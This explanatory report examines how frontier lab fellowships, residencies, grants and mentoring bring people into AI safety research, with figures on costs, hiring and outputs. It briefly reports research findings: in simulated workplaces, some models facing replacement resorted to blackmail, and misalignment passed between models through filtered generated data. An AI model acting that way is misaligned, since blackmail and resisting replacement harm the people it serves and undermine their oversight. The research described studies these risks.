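# Frontier lab fellowships, residencies and mentoring as routes into AI safety research

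## What are these programmes, and what is in dispute?

Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general AI models, also train and fund people who want to make such models safer. Anthropic and OpenAI run fellowships for outside researchers. OpenAI also employs newcomers through a residency and has given grants to universities, nonprofits and individuals. Staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind supervise researchers in programmes run by other organisations, such as MATS, a nonprofit with cohorts in Berkeley and London.

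AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, either through misuse by people or by acting on aims their makers did not intend. Much of it consists of experiments on language models. Some researchers try to understand a model's internal computations (interpretability), some build small, deliberately misbehaving models to study how the misbehaviour arises (model organisms), and some look for ways to supervise a system on tasks too hard for a person to check (scalable oversight). The field also includes policy research on what governments and companies should do about the risks.

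The labs have their own safety teams. The independent field is the safety work done outside the labs by nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR, university groups, government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, companies that specialise in safety, and individuals funded by grants.

Getting into either part is difficult for someone trained in another field. Anthropic said it started its fellowship partly because it knew of many capable engineers and researchers who were interested in safety but did not know how to move into it. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* likewise describes the supply of trained people as the bottleneck that MATS exists to remove.

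### Four arrangements

A fellowship is a fixed period of paid research with a mentor, usually without employment at the lab. A residency is a fixed-term job at a lab. With a grant, the lab pays for research done elsewhere. With external mentoring, the lab contributes little beyond the supervising employee's time.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who selects | Who employs | Who sets the topic | Expected afterwards |
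|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab fellowship (Anthropic Fellows, OpenAI Safety Fellowship) | The lab | The lab, at Anthropic with an outside recruiting partner | Not the lab | Lab priorities set the range; at Anthropic mentors propose projects and fellows choose among them | A paper or other research output; at Anthropic, perhaps a job offer |
| Lab residency (Google Brain, OpenAI) | The lab, as salary | The lab | The lab, for a fixed term | The host team, with varying freedom for the resident | At OpenAI, a permanent job if things go well |
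| Lab grant (OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants) | The lab, sometimes with a private donor | The lab | A university or nonprofit, or nobody | The grantee, with a steer towards directions the lab prefers | Research results, with no job attached |
| External mentoring (MATS) | The programme, with philanthropic money behind it | The programme and its mentors | Nobody: the fellow holds a private grant | The mentor's research agenda, within which the fellow works out a project | Further funded months for some, then the job market |

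The arrangements are less clear-cut than they look in the table. Anthropic's fellows are not its employees, but Anthropic pays them a weekly stipend, expects 40 hours a week, and assigns them mentors from its own staff, so for four months their position differs fairly little in practice from a junior research job. The main difference may be access, since fellows mostly work with open-source models and public interfaces rather than the company's internal systems.

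The organisations also overlap. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, manages applications and interviews for Anthropic's fellowship and houses some of the fellows. OpenAI (2026) offers its own safety fellows desks there. Constellation also runs its own fellowship, which Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* presents as a way to bring people into the field and connect them with mentors.

MATS is further from the labs, at least formally. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, its stipend counts as a private grant to an individual for independent research. Applicants apply to streams, each consisting of one or more mentors with a research agenda, and a matching process combines each side's ranking of the other. A mentor from a frontier lab therefore has a large say in who gets in, though the lab has none. Many MATS mentors do not work at labs.

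### From residencies to safety fellowships

The oldest of these programmes, the Google Brain Residency, offered a year of general machine-learning research and did not focus specifically on safety. Google launched it in October 2015, and the first residents arrived in June 2016. *Google Brain Residency Program* (Dean and Phillips, 2017) lists research subjects ranging from robotics to genetics. Metz and Liu (2017), both alumni of that first class, report in *The Google Brain Residency Program* that many residents stayed on the team as full-time employees when the year ended, while others left for doctoral programmes.

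OpenAI followed a similar course. It merged its Scholars and Fellows programmes into a six-month residency, whose first cohort began in April 2022. When it announced the change, OpenAI said it had made more than 20 full-time hires from the earlier programmes over three years, one in six of its technical staff at the time. Of the former participants it quoted, one worked in applied engineering, one managed a team building multimodal models, and one was about to join the alignment team. A residency of this kind can produce a safety researcher, but nothing in its design makes that likely. The residency still recruits from outside the industry. Fortune's *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from the ground up* (2025) describes its intake as people from neighbouring fields such as physics and neuroscience.

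MATS began in late 2021 as a trial run by the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, a university group concerned with catastrophic risks, with Evan Hubinger as the only mentor. Participants spent ten hours a week for six weeks reading and rewriting existing alignment research, and those who did well went on to two months of supervised research. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, recommended three grants totalling $195,000 for the programme.

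In December 2023, OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, offered $10 million in grants for research on how to align AI systems more capable than people. The programme, *Superalignment Fast Grants*, was open to academic labs, nonprofits, individuals and graduate students. OpenAI said it especially wanted applicants who had never worked on alignment.

Anthropic announced its Fellows Program about a year later, as a pilot for 10 to 15 people starting in March 2025. Anthropic now says it has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025. The programme has also broadened. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), a careers notice from September, lists tracks in reinforcement learning and in the performance of machine-learning systems alongside those in safety and security. The names of those two tracks leave open whether they involve capabilities work, meaning work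 whose main aim is to make models more able. From now on, a count of "Anthropic fellows" may therefore include people who are not in safety research.

The OpenAI Safety Fellowship, announced on 6 April 2026, is the newest of the group. Its first cohort runs from September 2026 to February 2027, so nobody has finished it yet. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) points out that the announcement appeared hours after a *New Yorker* investigation into how the company had dissolved its safety teams. One of these was the superalignment team, which OpenAI disbanded in May 2024, five months after offering the grants of the same name.

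### The dispute

Defenders of the programmes make two claims. The first is that they bring in researchers who would otherwise have stayed in fields such as software or physics. Anthropic wrote in its original announcement that it wanted to "expand the pool of researchers", and it is open to applicants with no record in safety. The second is that alumni go on to build things outside the labs. MATS says in *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* that about 80% of its alumni now work in AI safety or security, and that around 10% have co-founded start-ups in the area, including Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour. If these figures are roughly right, alumni of such programmes helped found some of the organisations that now employ safety researchers, perhaps because of their time in the programmes.

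Sceptics see these programmes as extended job interviews. A lab that has watched someone do research for four months knows far more about them than a nonprofit can learn from a work test and a few conversations, and it can make an offer before anyone else does. On this view, the labs get first pick of each year's newcomers, and independent organisations hire from those who remain.

The labs' recruiting material gives this reading considerable support. Anthropic tells prospective fellows that it is looking for people who would be interested in a full-time role there, though it does not guarantee anyone an offer. It reports that over 35% of past fellows later joined the company to work on safety. An earlier notice said that over 40% had received an offer, a figure that includes any who declined. In an advertisement for someone to lead the programme, Anthropic wrote that the fellowship and similar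 collaborations had recently led to a majority of new hires on its Alignment Science team. OpenAI's residency was always clearly meant to find talent, and the company calls the current version a "talent discovery engine".

The OpenAI fellowship has drawn a different complaint, which is in tension with the one about recruitment. The Next Web's account raises the worry that a company can pay outsiders to study safety without access to its internal systems, instead of rebuilding the teams it dissolved. On this view, too little of the work happens inside the lab. Both complaints may be fair, but about different programmes, so it is a mistake to argue about "lab programmes" as if they were all the same.

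The claim about new entrants and the claim about recruitment are also compatible. Suppose a programme admits 100 people. Without it, 40 of them would have found safety work in the independent field and 60 would never have entered safety research. Afterwards the lab hires 40, and the other 60 find safety jobs in the independent field. Safety research then has 60 more people than it would have had without the programme, the lab has filled 40 posts, and the independent field has gained 60 people instead of 40.

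If the lab instead hires 70, safety research as a whole still grows by 60, but the independent field ends up with 30 people instead of 40. A programme enlarges the independent field only if the share of participants who end up there is larger than the share who would have been there anyway. Over 35% of Anthropic's fellows joined the company, so at most 65% can have gone to the independent field, and the fellowship enlarges that field only if fewer than 65% would have worked there without it. This condition is weak and may well hold. But the calculation favours the programme, because it assumes that all the other fellows found safety work and that none of them took a post which an equally good person would have filled (displacement).

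The sum also leaves out the sceptic's point about quality. If the lab hires 40 people, they could all be newcomers, or they could be exactly the 40 who were already committed to safety. Either way, 60 people remain outside the lab, but in the second case the independent field has lost all of its experienced entrants and gained only beginners.

### Three things to measure

So the argument mixes three questions that need separate evidence: where participants work afterwards, whether the programme caused them to work there, and who decides what they study.

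The figures that programmes publish mostly do not show where people work, because they count safety jobs of every kind together. The 80% that MATS reports includes alumni at both Anthropic and Redwood Research, so both sides of the dispute can cite it. These figures also come from the programmes themselves, which have an interest in a high number.

Even with a full list of employers, someone would have to decide which of them are independent. Government institutes, universities and nonprofits are fairly clear cases. A separate safety company is less clear, because although it does not build frontier models and its staff do not answer to a lab, its customers may be labs and its research may depend on the access that labs choose to give it. Individuals on grants are harder still to classify. A doctoral student with a fellowship from OpenAI's 2023 programme was based at a university but received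 a $75,000 stipend from a frontier lab, plus another $75,000 for computing and research costs. An Anthropic fellow is not an employee in the ordinary sense and would count as independent on a strict reading, which seems wrong when one company provides the fellow's pay, mentor and list of possible projects. The workable rule is to classify people by their employer after the programme ends and record separately where the money comes from. This leaves some odd cases and gives only a snapshot, since people who start at a nonprofit can join a lab a year later.

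It is easier to find out where a programme's alumni work than whether the programme caused them to work there. Programmes choose applicants who are able and already keen, and who might have entered safety research without help. A list of alumni and their jobs therefore can't separate the effect of the programme from the effect of selection. The natural comparison is with rejected applicants who scored just below the cutoff. If most of them are also in safety research a few years later, the programme changed less than its alumni page suggests, though it might still have helped people get there sooner or become better at the work.

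Even if every participant left for a university, there would still be a question of who decides what is studied. OpenAI's grants named preferred directions, and the first listed was weak-to-strong generalisation, the study of how a strong model behaves when it learns from a weaker supervisor. A professor who took up that subject with OpenAI's money was working on the lab's question, though she was not its employee. She may have thought it the best question available, in which case the money only helped her do work she already wanted to do. Outside researchers can also influence what labs study. A MATS fellow who spends three months on a problem set by a mentor at METR and then takes a job at Anthropic could bring that problem along.

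## How does the Anthropic Fellows program work, and where did its fellows go?

Unlike OpenAI's safety fellowship, Anthropic's already has alumni. The company publishes how many of them wrote papers and how many it hired, but it says very little about the others.

When Anthropic announced the pilot, it wanted the field to have more safety researchers, with a wider range of perspectives. Its staff had completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators over the previous year, and the company had concluded that supporting people in their first safety project would also speed up work on its own safety priorities.

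Those reasons imply different standards of success. A good paper on one of Anthropic's priorities helps the company even if the fellow who wrote it goes back to a job in finance, but the pool of safety researchers grows only if the fellow stays in the field. Anthropic seems to depend on the papers. In its 2025 advertisement for a programme lead, it credited the fellowship and similar collaborations with a majority of recent papers from its Alignment Science team. It would therefore have a reason to run the programme even if it never hired a fellow.

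### From application to research

Anthropic described its selection process most fully for the cohort of October 2025. It first asked for a written application and references from people who had worked with the applicant. Applicants then took a 90-minute Python test, which involved reorganising code and adapting it to new requirements, and a 55-minute coding interview with no machine learning in it. Research came up only in the final round, which consisted of a 15-minute conversation about research ideas with a team lead and a five-hour take-home project followed by a half-hour review. Applicants who completed every stage spent a little over eight hours on tests and interviews.

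The early filtering was therefore mostly on programming. That fits the aim of bringing in engineers from other fields, who may code very well without knowing anything about alignment. It probably also turned away some people who had good ideas about safety but only average Python skills. Anthropic's 2026 postings give less detail but describe broadly the same process.

Applicants don't need a doctorate, publications or experience in machine learning. They do need the right to work in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, because Anthropic sponsors visas for permanent staff but not for fellows.

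Unlike MATS, Anthropic admits people before matching them with a mentor. The programme lead collects proposals from Anthropic's researchers, coordinates the selection of the best ones and matches fellows with mentors. Fellows help shape the project they choose. The October 2025 cohort was due to settle its projects over several discussion sessions in the first week.

The fellowship's pilot ran for six months. For the October 2025 cohort, Anthropic cut the basic term to about two months and offered another four to fellows whose work was going well. The standard term is now four months, with a possible extension.

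In the pilot, Anthropic wanted every fellow to finish a paper as first or joint first author. It now asks for a public output, such as a paper submission. Fellows mostly use public tools, so those who move to a university can keep using the same methods. But fellows presumably learn less than employees do about how Anthropic trains its models.

The fellowship may lead to a job offer. In its 2025 posting, Anthropic told applicants that outside collaborations had given its teams "substantial evidence that someone might be a good hire".

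### What one fellow costs

For the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic offered each fellow $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for computing. Over four months, or a little more than 17 weeks, the stipend comes to about $67,000 and the computing to about $60,000, for a total of about $127,000 per fellow. *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026) puts the stipend at a little more than $65,000, which matches exactly 17 weeks. The total excludes benefits, desk space, any fee to Constellation and the mentors' time, which may well be the most expensive item, though Anthropic gives no figure for it.

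In August 2025, Anthropic advertised a stipend of $2,100 a week, equivalent to about $109,000 a year. Within months, it had raised the stipend to the equivalent of about $200,000 a year. Anthropic doesn't say why in its postings, but a plausible reason is that the mid-career engineers it wanted already had well-paid jobs.

The stipend may have risen again for some fellows. The jobs site h.careers has a copy of Anthropic's economics and policy posting for January 2027, which lists $4,615 a week, or about $80,000 over four months. Another jobs site, WFH.team, has a copy of a posting for engineers in the same cohort, *Anthropic Fellows Program, ML Systems & Reinforcement Learning*, which still lists $3,850 a week. Either the tracks pay differently or one of the copies is out of date.

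Fellows are not Anthropic employees. Anthropic's 2025 posting said that a "third-party talent partner" would employ the American fellows, who could get medical insurance and a retirement plan. Legally, these fellows were closer to agency staff than to scholars on a grant, even though Anthropic supplied the money and the mentors.

### What the fellows produced

Two of the best-known projects illustrate the work. In the first, the fellows Alex Cloud and Minh Le, with several colleagues, studied what they called subliminal learning. Developers commonly train one model on text that another has generated, and the team asked whether the model being trained could pick up traits that the text never mentions. They had a "teacher" model that preferred owls generate sequences of numbers, then trained a "student" model on those numbers. The student came to prefer owls too.

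According to Anthropic, misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way, even after rigorous filtering of the data. Removing whatever looks bad from generated training data may therefore not be enough to make it safe. However, the effect appeared only when the teacher and student were both made by further training the same base model.

For the project on agentic misalignment, fellows tested 16 frontier models from several developers in simulated workplaces, where the models could read sensitive information and send emails without approval. When the models faced replacement, or a conflict between their goals and the company's, some resorted to harmful acts, including blackmail. This is good evidence that models from different labs can behave this way. Because the fellows designed the situations to put the models under pressure, it is weak evidence of how often they would do so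 in ordinary office use.

Anyone can use these projects' findings, and some fellows have also released tools. One group published software that traces the internal steps a language model takes to reach an output, and researchers elsewhere can now use it on supported models. Other work has gone directly into Anthropic's products. One fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) from only a handful of examples. Anthropic calls this a key component of its ASL-3 safeguards, the protections it applies to models it considers more dangerous.

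The publication rate Anthropic reports has fallen as the programme has grown. Over 80% of the first cohort produced papers, as Rumage also reports. In its January 2026 postings, Anthropic attributed the 80% figure to its "previous cohorts", and by mid-year to "one of our earlier cohorts". In its latest announcement, from autumn 2026, it says over 65% of fellows have published work from their fellowship.

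The fall may be smaller than it looks, because fellows can produce a paper before they publish it, and the later figure may include people who finished only recently. Still, the share who finish a paper probably fell somewhat as the programme grew from about a dozen people to more than 200. If the 65% applies to all 200, at least 130 people have published something, though the number of papers will be lower because fellows often write together.

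### Offers and hires

The best-known figure about the programme is that over 40% of the first cohort went on to work full-time at Anthropic. A copy of the company's earlier announcement on the website Gravityer still has that wording. Blockchain.News' *Anthropic AI Fellows Program* (2025), dated 11 December 2025, traces the claim to a post by Anthropic on X. In the postings with a deadline a month later, Anthropic wrote instead that over 40% "received a full-time offer", and it has since changed the figure twice.

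| Date | Fellows covered | Offers or hires | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | First cohort | Hires | Over 40% |
| January 2026 | "Previous cohorts" | Offers | Over 40% |
| Mid-2026 | "Previous cohorts" | Offers | 25–50% |
| Autumn 2026 | "Past cohorts" | Hires, to work on safety | Over 35% |

Fellows can decline offers, so the share who received one can't be lower than the share who joined, and will usually be higher. Both 40% statements can still be true, because each gives only a minimum. For example, if the first cohort had 12 fellows, and seven received offers and five accepted, both shares would be over 40%. Or perhaps everyone accepted, or the posting was loosely worded.

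Independent organisations that want to hire from the programme would like to know how many fellows declined an offer, because those fellows were good enough for a frontier lab and chose to work elsewhere.

The first cohort was also very small. Anthropic does not give its actual size in its announcements, but 40% of the planned 10 to 15 fellows is four to six people, and one person deciding differently would have moved the figure by 7 to 10 percentage points. The first cohort is therefore weak evidence of what a typical fellow can expect.

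The later figures cover more people. Anthropic's reinforcement learning posting gives a range of 25 to 50%, which presumably runs from the cohort with the fewest offers to the one with the most. "Over 35%" of 200 fellows would be at least 70 hires, but the 200 probably includes some who have not finished, so the number may be nearer 50 or 60. On either estimate, the share hired has fallen slightly since the first cohort, while the number hired has grown roughly tenfold.

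Together, these two figures also suggest that few fellows turn Anthropic down. If no cohort had an offer rate above 50%, the overall rate was at most 50%. Since over 35% of fellows joined, at least seven in ten of those with offers accepted. This assumes that both figures cover the same cohorts, which is uncertain because Anthropic published them some months apart.

Under the 2026 terms, a conversion rate of 35% means that Anthropic spends about $360,000 on stipends and computing for each person it hires. That would be a high recruitment cost, but the company also gets the papers, including those by fellows it doesn't hire.

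Anthropic says that it has "supported many more" fellows to work full-time on safety at other organisations, but it gives no number and names no employers. "Many more" could mean that these fellows outnumber those who joined Anthropic, or only that there are many of them in addition. The "other organisations" could include nonprofits, government institutes or rival frontier labs. Some fellows may have left safety altogether, and Anthropic's figures don't show how many.

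The programme lead's duties include working with recruiters to place successful fellows at Anthropic "and other safety research organizations". Most fellows have put their names to published work, so an outsider could spend a few days looking them up and recording where each now works. That would provide most of the missing information about where fellows went, but without a comparison group it would not show what the fellowship had caused.

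### From one track to several

The pilot covered only AI safety. In January 2026 Anthropic advertised a separate track in the related field of AI security, on the same terms, and asked people to apply to one or the other. Security fellows work on defences against cyberattacks, and in one project they built agents that found $4.6 million worth of vulnerabilities in blockchain contracts.

By mid-2026 the program had five tracks: safety, security, machine-learning systems and performance, reinforcement learning, and economics and societal impacts. For the January 2027 cohort, the economics and societal impacts track has become the Anthropic Institute Fellows, who work on economics and policy. How much of their work counts as safety research will depend on the topic. A study of how governments could respond to dangerous models would count, but a study of AI's effect on wages probably would not.

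Some of the work in the two engineering tracks is capabilities work. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives a score. A fellow in that track might build practice tasks that improve Claude, Anthropic's model, in a field the fellow knows well. Anthropic writes of "capabilities-focused projects" and supports the fellows working on them directly, while Constellation supports only the fellows in safety and security. The reinforcement learning track also offers safety-related practice tasks and research on how models generalise. In the machine-learning systems track, a fellow might build a simulator for AI chips, or computing infrastructure that other fellows need for their projects.

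Anthropic has changed how it describes the applicants it wants. In the January 2026 safety posting, it looked for people who were "motivated by reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI systems" and keen to move into safety research. In the reinforcement learning posting, it asks for people who care about making AI "safe and beneficial for society as a whole" and want to move into "empirical AI research", which someone with no particular interest in catastrophic risk could honestly say of themselves.

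In October 2026, Anthropic announced two more fellowships that are even further from the original idea. One is for scientists and engineers with doctorates, and the other, called Conceptual Reasoning, is for scholars in fields such as philosophy, economics and law. Business Today's *Anthropic opens applications for 2027 STEM & conceptual reasoning fellowships* describes the fellows' task as finding problems on which Claude falls short and building datasets and tests around them. More than 20 scientists took part in a pilot earlier that year, and Anthropic says their datasets now inform Claude's training.

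This fellowship is in most respects a short residency for experts. Fellows will have fixed-term contracts and normally work in San Francisco. NDTV's *Anthropic Opens 2 Fellowships Across Science, Engineering, Policy And Law* puts their pay at $100,000 to $167,000 for four months, between 1.5 and 2.5 times the stipend of a 2026 safety fellow.

The reasons Anthropic gave in 2024, such as a shortage of safety researchers, do not justify training people for capabilities work like making Claude better at chemistry. Anthropic said it added the new tracks because the safety programme had been a success and other teams could use the same format. Most likely, it had found a good way to test people and get research done, and saw no reason to limit it to one team. This lends some support to the sceptics who see the fellowship mainly as a means of recruitment, since recruitment is the most obvious thing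 the tracks have in common.

The safety track has not necessarily changed its purpose or lost anything. That depends on whether the tracks compete for the same mentors or applicants. Competition for mentors looks slight. Anthropic named 15 possible mentors for safety in January 2026 and seven for reinforcement learning some months later, with no overlap. In mid-2026, though, applicants to every track used the same portal, and Anthropic considered them for all tracks by default while asking which they preferred. Someone who had hoped to move into safety could therefore have received an offer to work on capabilities. For January 2027, Anthropic has given the two engineering tracks a separate application, which reduces that risk and should make it easier to report results for safety fellows separately, if the company chooses to.

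## What do OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other labs offer people from outside?

Anthropic uses one fellowship both to fund safety research and to find staff. OpenAI runs a separate programme for each purpose. Its Safety Fellowship pays outsiders to study safety for about five months, while its Residency employs people from other fields for six months, hoping to keep them. Google DeepMind doesn't seem to have its own safety fellowship, and reaches outside safety researchers mostly through other organisations.

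### The OpenAI Safety Fellowship

OpenAI announced the fellowship as a pilot to support independent research on safety and alignment and to develop "the next generation of talent". It did not say whether it hoped to hire any of the fellows, whereas Anthropic tells applicants that it is looking for future employees.

OpenAI defines safety broadly here. Its priority areas include severe misuse and the oversight of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision), but also ethics and methods that protect privacy. It invited applications from computer scientists, social scientists and specialists in human-computer interaction. Some fellows may therefore work on subjects quite far from the catastrophic risks that Anthropic asked its safety applicants to care about.

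OpenAI's fellows receive $3,850 a week and up to $15,000 a month for computing, according to Exame's *OpenAI lança programa de bolsas para engenheiros e pesquisadores* (2026). Anthropic offered the same amounts to its May and July 2026 cohorts, so OpenAI probably looked at what its rival paid. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) gives the length as six months, but the fellowship runs from 14 September to 5 February, which is only 21 weeks. Over that time, each fellow would receive a stipend of about $81,000 and up to about $71,000 for computing, for a total of up to roughly $150,000.

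Applicants had until 3 May to fill in a form about their careers and ambitions. Those who advanced had technical tests and interviews with mentors. OpenAI wanted people who could work full-time and preferred those who program in Python, but it did not require particular academic credentials, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026). Foreign applicants generally needed a student or exchange visa with permission to work in the United States, though OpenAI would consider other cases individually.

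Fellows can work remotely, but OpenAI recommends taking a desk at Constellation in Berkeley. OpenAI gave applicants a Constellation email address for questions, so the centre probably handles some of the administration, as it does for Anthropic. OpenAI fellows who work there are likely to meet Anthropic's fellows and Constellation's own, and may hear about jobs at other safety organisations.

Fellows receive credits for OpenAI's API, which lets outside developers send requests to its models, but no "internal system access". A fellow can use them to test whether a released model gives dangerous advice, or to build a benchmark of how well it resists manipulation. She can't see the model's training data, examine its internal computations or test unreleased versions. For interpretability research she would need a model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are public, and such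 a model may differ a good deal from the ones OpenAI sells.

OpenAI promised to notify successful applicants by 25 July. It does not appear to have published their names or number, and its announcement still included neither in late August. Outsiders therefore can't tell what the fellows did before or which projects they chose. Their research is due by 5 February 2027, and it will take longer to find out where they go next.

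### The timing of the launch

OpenAI posted the news on social media at 12:12 pm on 6 April, according to The Next Web. A few hours earlier, the *New Yorker* had published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, mainly about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Semafor's summary, *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026), people close to Altman had privately questioned whether they could trust him.

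Farrow and Marantz also reported that OpenAI had shut down its superalignment and AGI-readiness teams and no longer listed safety among its main activities in its tax filings. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the work people do.) When they asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, a company representative replied, "What do you mean by existential safety? That's not, like, a thing." The Next Web adds that OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. OpenAI had then closed three teams concerned with safety in under two years.

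Farrow pointed out the timing on social media. OpenAI must have needed weeks at least to arrange desks, mentors and an application form, so the timing doesn't show that it created the fellowship in response to the article. But the company knew the reporters were asking about safety, and it may have chosen the day for that reason. Even if it did, that is weak evidence about the quality of the programme.

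A more serious worry is that the fellowship might replace internal safety work. Unlike a safety team inside the company, a fellow with API credits can't study a model before release or argue for a delay, although she may find it easier than an employee would to report results that embarrass OpenAI. The fellowship probably didn't take much money from internal teams, since even 30 fellows would cost only about $4.5 million, excluding mentors' time. If OpenAI has neglected its own safety research, it would probably have done so without the fellowship too.

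Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced in November 2026 that staff from four research organisations would become "embedded assessors", who will examine how the company evaluates and manages risks. Sam Altman had promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access", and many safety researchers thought the terms fell far short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such arrangements and that it expects to deepen them.

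Still, unlike the fellows, the assessors will be able to use some of OpenAI's sensitive internal tools and models. One of the four organisations is Apollo Research, which MATS alumni helped found. Someone who goes from MATS to Apollo could therefore see more of OpenAI's internal systems than one of OpenAI's own safety fellows does.

### The OpenAI Residency

The Residency's purpose is much clearer. The programme's manager, Jackie Hehir, said in an August 2024 information session, later posted online (OpenAI, 2025), that OpenAI ideally wanted residents to stay on as permanent staff after their six months.

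Hehir said OpenAI had hired scientists from neighbouring fields and professional poker players, who turned out to be good at statistics. It has no formal education requirements, but it tests mathematics and programming, and Hehir said the technical standard was the same as for permanent staff. Residents go through different interviews, because the usual ones would favour people already trained in machine learning.

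OpenAI matches each resident with a research team before the start date. For the first 60 to 90 days, the resident works closely with a mentor, beginning with an introductory project. The resident then takes on a larger project that the team needs, and gives presentations halfway through the six-month residency and at the end. In 2024, the possible teams included those behind OpenAI's image and video generators. Residents could express an interest in safety, but the match also depended on their skills and on which teams had room.

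OpenAI's Residency page lists four publications, all from 2021 to 2023, which give some idea of the mix of research. One is interpretability research, in which a language model was used to explain individual neurons in another model. Another is about the economic effects of models that write code, and the other two are about mathematical problems. In the later of these two, the team trained a model to judge whether each step of a solution was correct, then used it to pick the highest-rated of many generated solutions. This makes a model better at mathematics, but checking the steps might also help people supervise its reasoning. Even with a complete list of residents' projects, people could disagree about how much of the Residency is safety research.

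OpenAI advertised its 2026 Residency in December 2025 and has since closed applications. OpenAI's *Residency 2026* (2025) lists a salary of about $18,300 a month, or $110,000 over six months, plus equity. In 2025 Fortune had put it at around $105,000. A resident's salary is equivalent to about $220,000 a year, similar to a safety fellow's stipend at about $200,000, but residents also get equity and employee benefits.

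OpenAI has not published a conversion rate. Hehir called it "really high" but below 100%, and said that every resident who had received an offer had accepted. If everyone accepts, the number of offers equals the number of hires, which avoids the confusion between the two in Anthropic's figures. A year later, Fortune reported that nearly all residents who perform well get an offer. This may not be separate evidence, because the article quotes Hehir from what was apparently the same information session, and it is hard to interpret without knowing how many residents perform well. OpenAI expected to take a little over 30 residents in 2024. If it kept 80% of them, that would be about 25 new employees from one year's intake.

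The Residency seems to bring new people into AI. A former resident who spoke at the session had worked at hedge funds, and said he would otherwise probably have stayed in finance or gone into academic mathematics. This is only his own guess, and he joined a general research team. The programme also takes people out of universities. Students have to leave their courses before starting the Residency, academics have to take formal leave, and Hehir suggested that the Residency could replace a doctorate in the field for some people. Anyone who would otherwise have done safety research at a university is a loss to independent safety research.

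### Google DeepMind and the other labs

Google DeepMind's *Student Researcher Program* is open to bachelor's, master's and doctoral students. Participants spend 12 to 24 weeks in a Google office, working with a host team at least four days a week. Google considers each applicant for all relevant positions across its AI teams, so a student may join a safety team or an unrelated one. Google DeepMind doesn't seem to publish how many students work on safety or how many it later hires.

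The company also funds places at other institutions. Its Academic Fellowships support postdoctoral researchers, including one at the Sanger Institute who will apply AI to genomics. Through Research Ready, which the company supports with two other funders, the University of Cambridge offered eight-week paid placements on AI projects in the summer of 2026. Neither scheme is specifically about safety. They might give someone a first experience of research before a later move into safety, but they can hardly be called routes into the field.

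The closest thing Google DeepMind offers to a safety fellowship is mentoring. MATS's *Google DeepMind* lists a stream in London whose mentors include Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist on the company's AGI safety and alignment team. One possible project is to study what happens when a model has a secret while developers are training its character. Other organisations select and support the people in MATS, so there is no group of "Google DeepMind fellows" in safety whose careers would be easy to follow. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) also announces a funding call, with several partners, that offers up to $10 million for outside research on the risks that arise when many AI systems interact.

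Meta, Microsoft and xAI may also have internships or fellowships that lead into safety work. OpenAI is the most useful lab for comparing fellowships with residencies, because it runs both and pays fellows and residents almost the same.

### A fellow and a resident compared

A resident has far better access to models than a fellow, who is limited to the API and whatever else OpenAI chooses to provide. OpenAI employs residents on the same basis as permanent staff, and the former resident at the information session thought that colleagues outside his team had assumed he was permanent. He could presumably use whatever internal models and tools his project required. Someone who wants to study how a change in training affects the safety of OpenAI's next model can only really do so from inside the company.

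Fellows probably have more freedom to publish than residents. OpenAI expects each fellow to produce something substantial, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset, and says it is especially interested in work relevant to the wider research community. It did not say in its announcement whether it will review drafts or can ask for changes. Residents have published papers too, but much of the company's research is confidential. At the session, Hehir assumed that the former resident could not discuss the details of his own project. The former resident instead described a published paper he had not worked on.

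A fellow should also find it easier to leave and take the project along. She has used an interface open to any paying customer, so she could continue at a university or a nonprofit if someone there paid for the computing. She might have difficulty continuing if OpenAI withdrew the model she had been testing. Her rights to the code and data will depend on her contract, and OpenAI did not include the terms in its announcement. A resident who leaves would almost certainly have to give up the internal models and code. He would keep what he had learned, which may be worth more to a new employer than the project itself.

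A resident is much more likely than a safety fellow to get a job at OpenAI. There is no hiring record yet for the safety fellows, and the closest comparison is Anthropic, where over 35% of past fellows joined the company. OpenAI's share could be lower, because it presents the fellowship as support for independent research, or similar, because mentors may want to keep someone they have worked with for five months. For someone who hopes to work outside the labs, having work to show other employers matters more than the chance of an offer from OpenAI. A fellow should finish with a public paper or benchmark, while a resident whom OpenAI turns down may have spent six months on work they are not allowed to describe.

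## Do research grants from labs build up groups outside them?

A researcher with a grant can stay where she is and keep working with her current colleagues, while the lab pays her directly or through her university or nonprofit. By default she gets no mentor from the lab, and nobody there watches her closely enough to decide whether to hire her. If fellowships are extended job interviews, as the sceptics say, a lab that wanted to support the independent field would do better to give grants.

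Grants can also reach people who would never apply for a fellowship. A professor with students to supervise can't easily spend four months as an Anthropic fellow, but she can put one or two of those students on a safety project if a grant pays for them. She may then go on supervising people in the field for decades, if she is still interested when the grant ends.

### The Superalignment Fast Grants

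OpenAI was in charge of the whole $10 million programme that it ran with Eric Schmidt. It offered grants of $100,000 to $2 million, and one-year fellowships of $150,000 for graduate students, which included money for computing. OpenAI hoped to pay the computing money directly to the students so that they, rather than their universities, would decide how to use it.

Recipients only had to send a short email every quarter and make their results public at the end. OpenAI promised to invite them to a Slack workspace with its researchers and planned to hold office hours. It could have spotted a few potential employees that way, but would have learned far less about them than a mentor learns about a fellow.

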